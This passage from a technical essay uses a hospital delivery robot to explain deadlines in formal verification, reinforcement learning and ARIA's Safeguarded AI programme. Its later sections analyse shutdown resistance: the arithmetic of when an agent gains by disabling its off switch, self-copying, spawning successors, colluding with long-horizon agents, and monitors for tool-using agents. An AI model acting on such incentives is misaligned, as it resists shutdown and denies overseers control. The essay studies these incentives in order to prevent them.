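In a second version of the reward, a punctual trip earns 10 in total and a failed one $-10$. A policy that is punctual with probability $P$ earns $20P - 10$ on average. If its average is within 1 of the best possible, its chance of being punctual is within 5 percentage points of the best possible.

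The two tests that avoid an obstacle gave the following success rates, where both a late arrival and a collision count as failures.

| Task and deadline | Deadline reward | Reward from temporal logic | Reward for distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| motor position, 15 steps | 86.5% | 76.1% | 5.9% |
| motor position, 20 steps | 96.7% | 94.8% | 9.4% |
| motor position, 30 steps | 100.0% | 99.9% | 16.0% |
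| attitude of a rigid body, 15 steps | 62.7% | 54.0% | 7.0% |
| attitude of a rigid body, 20 steps | 81.0% | 70.4% | 7.9% |
| attitude of a rigid body, 30 steps | 97.2% | 93.8% | 9.0% |

The deadline reward helps most when the deadline is short. The temporal-logic reward encourages speed, which is increasingly enough on its own as the deadline gets longer. The deadline reward makes policies more likely to finish on time but doesn't guarantee it, since even the best policy failed on more than a third of the attitude trials at 15 steps.

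Liu and colleagues penalize collisions and late arrivals equally. At the fork with 9 steps left, the shortcut would have an expected reward of $0.98 \cdot 10 - 0.02 \cdot 10 = 9.6$ and the safe route $-10$, so their robot would take the shortcut. A hospital using this method would need to add a safety shield or make the collision penalty much larger.

### What a learner can guarantee from finite experience

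Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, study how many samples a learner needs to find a near-optimal policy for a requirement in linear temporal logic. The learner doesn't know the probabilities in its environment and can only sample from it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must find a policy whose chance of satisfying the requirement is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. A number of samples that depends only on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions must be enough for every environment of that size. They prove that this is possible exactly when, for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether it satisfies the requirement.

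A small example shows why "eventually" fails. The robot must commit to one of two lifts. One is broken and never arrives. The other arrives at each tick with probability $p$, but the robot is not told $p$ or which lift works. If $p$ is one in a hundred million, the robot has at most a 1% chance of seeing a lift arrive in a million ticks. It will probably have to guess, and a wrong guess reduces its chance of eventually delivering from 1 to 0. Observing for longer does not solve the problem, because $p$ could be even smaller.

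With a deadline of 120 ticks, the same guess hardly matters, because even the working lift has only about a one-in-a-million chance of arriving in time. If $p$ is large enough to make a difference within 120 ticks, a limited number of observations will show it.

Safety properties, like liveness properties, can be impossible to learn with this guarantee. One example is "never touches a person". Suppose the robot touches someone with probability $p$ per tick in one corridor and never does in another. Over an endless run, contact is certain in the first corridor and impossible in the second, and again no fixed number of samples is enough to tell them apart. "Every request gets a delivery within 120 ticks" cannot be learned with this guarantee either, because there is always another request to come. The hospital has to limit the whole requirement, for example to one shift of 28,800 ticks.

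The theorem is about the worst case over all environments. If the hospital knows that a working lift comes with probability at least 0.01 per tick, the robot can watch one lift for 460 ticks. A working lift will come at least once in that time with probability at least 99%.

An appendix to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) traces earlier methods for learning from temporal logic to a 2014 proposal by Sadigh and others, which turned formulas into automata that assign rewards. Hahn and others found counterexamples to that translation in 2019 and proposed a corrected one. All these methods have extra parameters, and the best policy for the rewards is guaranteed to be the best for the formula only in a limit that the parameters never reach.

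*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* extends the guarantee to objectives whose value one can compute to any desired accuracy from a long enough finite part of the run. A score that falls by 1% for every tick of waiting qualifies, because a delivery after tick 1,000 can add at most 0.00004 to it.

Another reply keeps "eventually" and adds a parameter. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives an algorithm that works for all LTL requirements and uses a number of samples polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time. The recurrence time is roughly how long a finite run must be to show, with high probability, the behaviour that an infinite run repeats for ever. The result is compatible with the theorem of Yang and colleagues because, in the lift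 example, the recurrence time grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. To know in advance how many samples are enough, the hospital would need an upper bound on the recurrence time, which is also a time limit, but on the environment rather than the robot.

### Proofs for continuous motion

Games and learning algorithms usually divide motion into steps, so engineers who describe a robot by differential equations need other proofs. Suppose a robot approaches a seated patient from 4 m away, and its speed in metres per second is always half its distance $d$ in metres. Then $d' = -d/2$, where $d'$ is the rate at which $d$ changes.

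An engineer can prove safety with a barrier function, which is positive in safe states, by showing that it never falls to zero. Here the barrier function can be $d$, the robot's distance from the patient. The robot's speed is proportional to $d$, so $d = 4e^{-t/2}$ stays above zero and the robot never touches the patient. A barrier function plays the same role as an invariant, and it doesn't prove that the robot makes progress, since a parked robot has one too.

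A Lyapunov function proves that a system approaches its goal. It is zero at the goal and, everywhere else, positive and decreasing over time. For the robot, $d^2$ has these properties, so the robot gets arbitrarily close to the patient. It never arrives, however, and a Lyapunov function alone does not limit how long getting close takes.

Proving that a system reaches its goal within a stated time requires a quantity that falls at some minimum rate until the system gets there. If $V$ is positive before the goal and $V' \le -r$ for a constant $r > 0$, the system arrives within $V(0)/r$ seconds. Suppose the robot only has to come within 0.5 m of the patient, and take $V = d - 0.5$. The robot moves at 0.25 m/s or faster until it gets there, so it covers the 3.5 m within 14 seconds. It actually arrives in 4.2 seconds because it moves much faster at the start. If the goal were the patient's own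 position, the speed would have no positive minimum and the proof would fail.

| Proof | What the engineer has to show | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| barrier function | the function never falls to zero | the robot stays safe |
| Lyapunov function | the function falls everywhere except at the goal | the robot approaches the goal, perhaps without arriving |
| timed arrival | the function falls at a minimum rate until the goal | the robot arrives by a known time |

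A deadline proof doesn't replace a barrier function, because a robot could hit someone and still arrive on time. The robot in the example has both a deadline proof and a barrier function, because its goal lies 0.5 m short of the patient.

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Liveness for Differential Equations*, Tan and Platzer (2019) build proofs of arrival out of safety proofs by adding a clock $t$ to the equations. In the example, the engineer would prove the invariant that $V \le 3.5 - 0.25t$ as long as the robot has not arrived. After 14 seconds, $V$ would have to be zero or less, so the robot must have arrived by then.

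This argument assumes that the motion lasts for 14 seconds, but some differential equations have solutions that end sooner. If $x' = x^2$ and $x$ starts at 1, then $x$ grows without bound as time approaches 1 second, and the model does not describe what happens afterwards. The system then cannot reach a goal that takes 2 seconds, much as a Zeno run never reaches its deadline. Tan and Platzer therefore require a proof that the solution lasts long enough. Linear equations, such as the robot's, have solutions for all time. For other equations, it helps to show that the system stays within a bounded region until it reaches its goal.

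Tan and Platzer surveyed published arguments for proving arrival and found subtle errors in many of them. They also warn against a plausible rule for such proofs. Suppose the robot must stay in a marked lane up to and including the moment it reaches the ward. Showing that it stays in the lane for as long as it has not arrived is not enough, because it could leave the lane at the instant of arrival.

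## Time limits in proposals for AI with formal guarantees

Proposals for AI systems with formal guarantees use time limits for two purposes. A limit on the guarantee restricts it to the period over which people can predict the system's surroundings. A limit on the task gives the system less reason to resist being switched off or to gain influence that would be useful only later.

### Guarantees with a start and an end

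ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds a programme on AI with formal guarantees. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a plan for a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI controller operate only within agreed limits. AI systems would help build a mathematical model of the controller's surroundings and search for a proof that the controller meets its specification in that model. A much simpler program would then check the proof.

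These proofs would typically establish claims of the form

$$A(x(t_0)) \;\Rightarrow\; p_1 \le \Pr[B(x(t_1))] \le p_2,$$

where $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$. In words, if $A$ holds at time $t_0$, the probability that $B$ holds at time $t_1$ lies between $p_1$ and $p_2$. For the hospital robot, $A$ could be "a request has just arrived and the battery is charged", $t_1$ could be 120 ticks after $t_0$, and $B$ could be "the parcel has arrived", with a probability between 0.999 and 1. This is a soft deadline like the one for the radio link. Because $B$ describes only the state at $t_1$, the state needs a variable that records contacts if $B$ is also to rule out a collision on the way.

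Chaining such guarantees can cover a longer time. A shift of 28,800 ticks contains 240 periods of 120 ticks. Suppose that in each period the robot has at most a one in a million chance of touching someone or of ending in a state that the next guarantee doesn't cover. The chance of a contact during the shift is then at most 0.00024. After a million periods, or 3.8 years at one tick per second, this upper bound reaches 1 and is no longer informative.

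Dalrymple also wanted to train policies with finite-horizon guarantees, which cover a finite number of steps. If the verifier can't confirm that the main policy is safe, a more cautious backup policy takes over.

If the horizon is too short, this switch can come too late. On the hospital map used earlier for synthesis, the ramp leads only to the loading dock, where the robot may hit a driver. Suppose the robot checks before each move that it can avoid contact for two more steps. In the corridor, moving onto the ramp passes this check because the first possible contact is three steps away. Once the robot is on the ramp, the check fails, but no backup policy can help because the ramp has no other exit. A three-step check would have kept the robot off the ramp. Requiring the last state within the horizon to belong to $W$, the set of states from which the robot can stay safe forever, solves the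 problem on any map.

### What the 2026 version keeps

ARIA published a second version of the thesis in May 2026. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had progressed faster than expected and that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme therefore moved £18 million from training AI systems to building tools for modelling and proof. This ended the part of the programme that was to train finite-horizon policies.

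The form with $t_0$ and $t_1$ is gone too. Specifications are still probabilistic claims in temporal logic, for example an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. They may contain deadlines but don't have to. The combination of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller is still a possible application, although the first applications are in cybersecurity. Among the later ones, Ammann lists real-time scheduling with limits on running times, which needs ordinary deadlines.

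Both versions mention reach-avoid supermartingales, certificates that prove progress and safety together without a fixed end time. Such a certificate is a function $V$ of the state that is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and is at least $1/(1-p)$ in every unsafe state. Until the robot reaches its goal or $V$ reaches $1/(1-p)$, each step must lower $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$ on average. The chance that $V$ ever reaches $1/(1-p)$ is then at most $1-p$, so the robot reaches its goal safely with probability at least $p$.

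This certificate also implies a deadline. Since $V$ starts at 1 or less and falls by $\varepsilon$ per step on average, the average time until the robot arrives or $V$ gets too high is at most $1/\varepsilon$ steps. The chance that neither has happened after $k$ steps is at most $1/(\varepsilon k)$, so the robot arrives safely within $k$ steps with probability at least

$$p - \frac{1}{\varepsilon k}.$$

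For $p = 0.999$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the average time is at most 100 steps, but a guarantee of 0.998 requires a deadline of 100,000 steps. A certificate built for a specific deadline would usually give a much tighter bound.

### A model that is slightly wrong at every step

A proof about a model applies to the real robot only while the model is right. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification with a horizon of $n$ steps and a model that is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model then satisfies it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this gives the following:

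| Horizon | Probability that the guarantee holds is at least |
|---|---|
| 120 steps (one delivery) | 0.988 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.905 |
| 28,800 steps (one shift) | 0.056 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.00005 |

These are lower limits, because a robot whose model goes wrong during a shift may still do no harm, although the proof no longer rules harm out. To get a limit of 0.99 for a whole shift, the hospital needs an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00000035. Supporting that figure from logs alone, with the usual 5% risk of error, would take about 300 shifts with no mistakes in the model.

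The formula also requires $\varepsilon$ to bound the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If $\varepsilon$ only bounds the average over all runs, errors at different steps could fall in different runs, and the lower bound on the chance of a run without errors drops to $1 - n\varepsilon$. The two lower bounds are close at 1,000 steps (0.905 and 0.900), but at 10,000 steps they are 0.37 and 0.

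An error rate measured this month may not hold next year. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them. They also expect powerful AI itself to create unprecedented situations. They conclude that long-horizon guarantees are difficult to get from tests alone and require a model. A model at least makes explicit which assumptions have to stay true, so a monitor can check them while the robot works. If the monitor caught 99% of the model's errors early enough for a safe backup policy to take over, the effective $\varepsilon$ would fall to 0.000001, and the limit for a shift would rise from 0.056 to 0.97.

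In the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues also say that a safety specification cannot include "unbounded evaluations of the world-state". This rule limits the value that the specification assigns to outcomes rather than the time allowed. An AI system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, because it then has no reason to keep optimising. "Every request eventually gets a delivery" meets the rule without a time limit, since a run either satisfies it or doesn't. "Save the hospital as much money as possible by midnight" breaks the rule despite its deadline, because its value is unbounded.

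### A verifier that is right eventually

The word "eventually" can also describe the verifier's work. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier would cover every input if it ran forever. At level 8, a formula also gives how much remains uncovered after a finite time.

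The difference between levels 7 and 8 resembles the one between a response property and a deadline. A hospital that stops a level-7 verifier after a week knows that the verifier would eventually have found any fault, but not how likely it is that a fault remains. With a level-8 verifier, it can quantify the remaining risk. Dalrymple and colleagues require level 8 or higher for strong guarantees. After its first revision, ARIA's original thesis also accepted level 7.

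### How far ahead a model can reach

Critics of formal verification for AI argue that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. In their view, engineers can at best prove things about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods, and the most serious threats involve people, whom nobody can model in detail. Even a perfect model, they add, would need accurate data about the starting state.

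The accuracy of the starting data matters more as the time horizon grows. Suppose the robot's estimate of a trolley's position is off by 1 cm, and the error doubles every 10 seconds. The error is 64 cm after one minute and more than 10 m after 100 seconds. Dalrymple partly concedes this point in his thesis by looking for applications that are "predictable in principle" and easy to measure.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. It can allow a set of possible behaviours for each person, instead of predicting one, and the proof must then cover all of them. If the model's only assumption is that people move at 2 m/s or less, it is wrong only when somebody runs. But a person may then be anywhere within 2 m of their starting point after one second and within 20 m after ten, so no fixed ten-second route through a busy corridor is provably safe in this model.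 A robot that looks again at every tick and brakes when someone comes near may still be provably safe, because its proof covers its reactions as well as its route.

Their next reply is that an AI system could only be a serious danger if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because the robot can cross the hospital reliably without predicting where the visitors will be in ten minutes. It corrects its course as it goes. A dangerous system could likewise succeed by making corrections, and humans may be unable to audit whatever model it uses.

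A more convincing defence is that many useful guarantees don't require predicting far ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrower tasks, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain known pathogens. Checking a DNA sequence against a list doesn't require simulating a human body over several years. The critics' objection still applies to determining whether an unknown sequence is harmful.

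Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, also argues that valid bounds on probability can be computed in finite time, even for models with continuous states. The bounds may be too loose to justify using a policy, but then the policy isn't used and harms nobody. This argument doesn't cover cases where the model itself is wrong. He gave his broader plan for safe AI, the Open Agency Architecture, about a 30% chance of working in time.

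### Why an agent with a deadline has less to gain

The other use of time limits concerns what an AI system has reason to do. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about an agent whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a human might switch the agent off and the agent has a button that disables the human, the best policy for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, even if the agent has no survival instinct. *The shutdown problem* lists other things that advanced agents could do for the same reason, such as making threats or copying themselves to new servers.

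How much an agent gains by resisting depends on how much work lies ahead. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each tick of work and has $H$ ticks left. With probability $q$, someone will switch it off at once, unless it first spends $c$ ticks disabling the switch. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects $(1-q)H$ points. If it disables the switch, it gets $H - c$. Disabling the switch therefore pays only if

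$$H > \frac{c}{q}.$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $c = 600$, a robot gains by disabling the switch only if more than 60,000 ticks remain. A robot that counts points forever therefore has a reason to disable it, but one that works a single shift of 28,800 ticks does not. If disabling the switch takes only 100 ticks, the threshold falls to 10,000, and even the single-shift robot has a reason to do it early in its shift.

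A designer can also make the agent switch itself off on time. In davidad's version, a shutdown timer is part of the score by which training selects a policy, and nothing that happens after the timer expires counts towards the reward. Suppose each tick of a task of $T$ ticks earns between 0 and 1 point, and an agent that is still running afterwards loses $CT$ points. A policy that is still running with probability $f$ earns at most

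$$T - fCT = T(1 - fC).$$

A policy that is certain to shut down earns at least 0, so the best policy has $f \le 1/C$, which is 0.001 for $C = 1{,}000$.

This argument assumes that shutdown can be guaranteed and that training finds the best policy for the reward. Training may instead produce a system that pursues some other aim, called an inner alignment failure. davidad acknowledges this exception and relies on formal verification to rule it out. An agent that is unsure whether its clock is right may also keep working after the deadline, or take precautions to make sure it has really shut down.

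A timer doesn't make the agent obey an earlier order to stop, as the 100-tick example shows. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such systems might manipulate people into shutting them down, though Goldstein and Robinson think designers can overcome this problem. A timer avoids this particular problem because the deadline comes whatever the agent does to people.

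Hardware can enforce the limit regardless of the agent's aims. Dalrymple and colleagues mention AI hardware that is provably time-limited, or "mortal". Such hardware enforces "the agent stops running here by tick 28,800", but it doesn't prevent the agent from copying itself elsewhere before then.

### Harm after the deadline

An agent that ignores everything after its deadline has no reason to cause harm later, but it also has no reason to avoid causing it. Suppose the robot props open a fire door to save ten seconds and delivers on time. The door is still open that night when a fire starts. The robot's reward includes no penalty for this, and a guarantee that ends with the delivery doesn't cover it.

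The hospital can add conditions on the state at the deadline, such as "all fire doors are closed and the robot is parked". In ARIA's original form, these conditions belong in $B$. This works when people know which states are harmless. It's harder if a repair robot glues a ceiling panel that will hold only until next week. To judge the panel's state at the deadline, the verifier has to predict what happens to it afterwards. The model then has to cover a longer period than the task, and the limit $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ must use that longer period.

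Other agents can also bring long-term aims into a short task. An agent that learns by imitating people may copy their long-term plans along with their skills. Another company's purchasing agent with long-term aims might clear the lift for the robot today in return for access to the hospital's records next month. The trade helps the robot deliver on time, and the harm comes after its deadline. An agent may similarly have reason to make a successor with no time limit, since the successor can help with the present task. Forbidding these actions requires safety requirements that apply throughout the task, such as "never starts another agent".

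### Tasks renewed every shift

Hospitals need deliveries every day, so the robot starts a new task after each deadline. In davidad's Open Agency Architecture, top-level agents would run for a few days, and people would then decide whether to deploy them again. These agents would start narrower ones with much shorter time limits, and a model would decide automatically whether to renew the narrower agents.

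Renewal can restore the incentives that the deadline removed. In the earlier example, disabling the switch takes 600 ticks that the robot could have spent working. Suppose there is a 1% chance in every shift that someone will switch the robot off at the start. Disabling the switch then saves an average of 288 ticks per shift. This is less than the time lost if only one shift counts, but if the switch stays disabled, the total saving exceeds the loss after three shifts. Training on each shift separately gives the robot no incentive to disable the switch. But if the hospital compares several versions of the software each month and keeps the one with the most deliveries, this selection favours versions that disable the switch, even though each task still ends after one shift.

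Training therefore has to stop at the same boundary as the task. davidad adds the condition that a pause must prevent later rewards from shaping the agent's earlier decisions through training. The hospital should also check what passes from one shift to the next, such as the state of the switch and the robot's memory. A person who approves each renewal can do this. The automatically renewed agents go without human review for the few days that the agent above them runs, however short their own tasks are.

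### Tool-using agents and their ticks

An AI agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, such as a database search or an email program. A shield for such an agent checks the model's tool calls and can block a call before it takes effect. Suppose the hospital uses an agent to read messages from the wards, open a ticket for each request and dispatch the robot.

| Rule for the agent | Class | What the checker can do |
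|---|---|---|
| Never email a patient's record to an outside address | safety | block the email |
| Never unlock the medicine drawer before a badge scan | safety | block the call until the log contains a scan |
| Make at most 50 calls per task | safety | block the 51st call |
| Eventually close every ticket | liveness | blocking calls is not enough |
| Close every ticket within 20 calls of opening it | safety, because of the limit | allow only the closing call when one call is left, or close the ticket itself |

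Blocking is enough for the first three rules, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them. Closing tickets requires a call that the model may never make, so the checker needs its own fallback action.

Rules can also conflict. If the agent has 50 calls and must close all its tickets before the calls run out, the checker should let it open a ticket only if enough calls will remain to close every open one. With five calls left and two tickets open, the agent may open a third, which leaves four calls to close three tickets. It may not open a fourth straight away, because that would leave three calls to close four tickets.

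The last rule in the table counts calls as ticks, so its clock stops when the agent makes no calls. An agent that opens a ticket and then writes text for an hour doesn't violate the rule, because it hasn't used any of its 20 calls. Abadi and Lamport's model had the same problem when it met its deadlines by stopping time. A deadline in seconds solves this, because the clock runs whatever the agent does. Counting the words or word fragments that the model produces doesn't, since it produces none while it waits for a slow tool. A deadline in seconds is less predictable, though, because a database search that normally takes one second may take a minute when the hospital is busy. The hospital could use both, with a limit in calls to stop the agent from making many unnecessary calls and a longer limit in seconds to catch an agent that has stalled. If the agent can start helper agents, their calls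 have to count toward the same limit, or five helpers with 20 calls each could make 100 calls on one ticket.

Even a deadline in seconds guarantees only that the agent closes the ticket, which it can do with one call whether or not the parcel has arrived. The checker should therefore reject that call until a nurse has scanned the parcel. The agent then cannot meet the deadline by itself, so the rule also needs a fallback, such as calling a porter shortly before the deadline.
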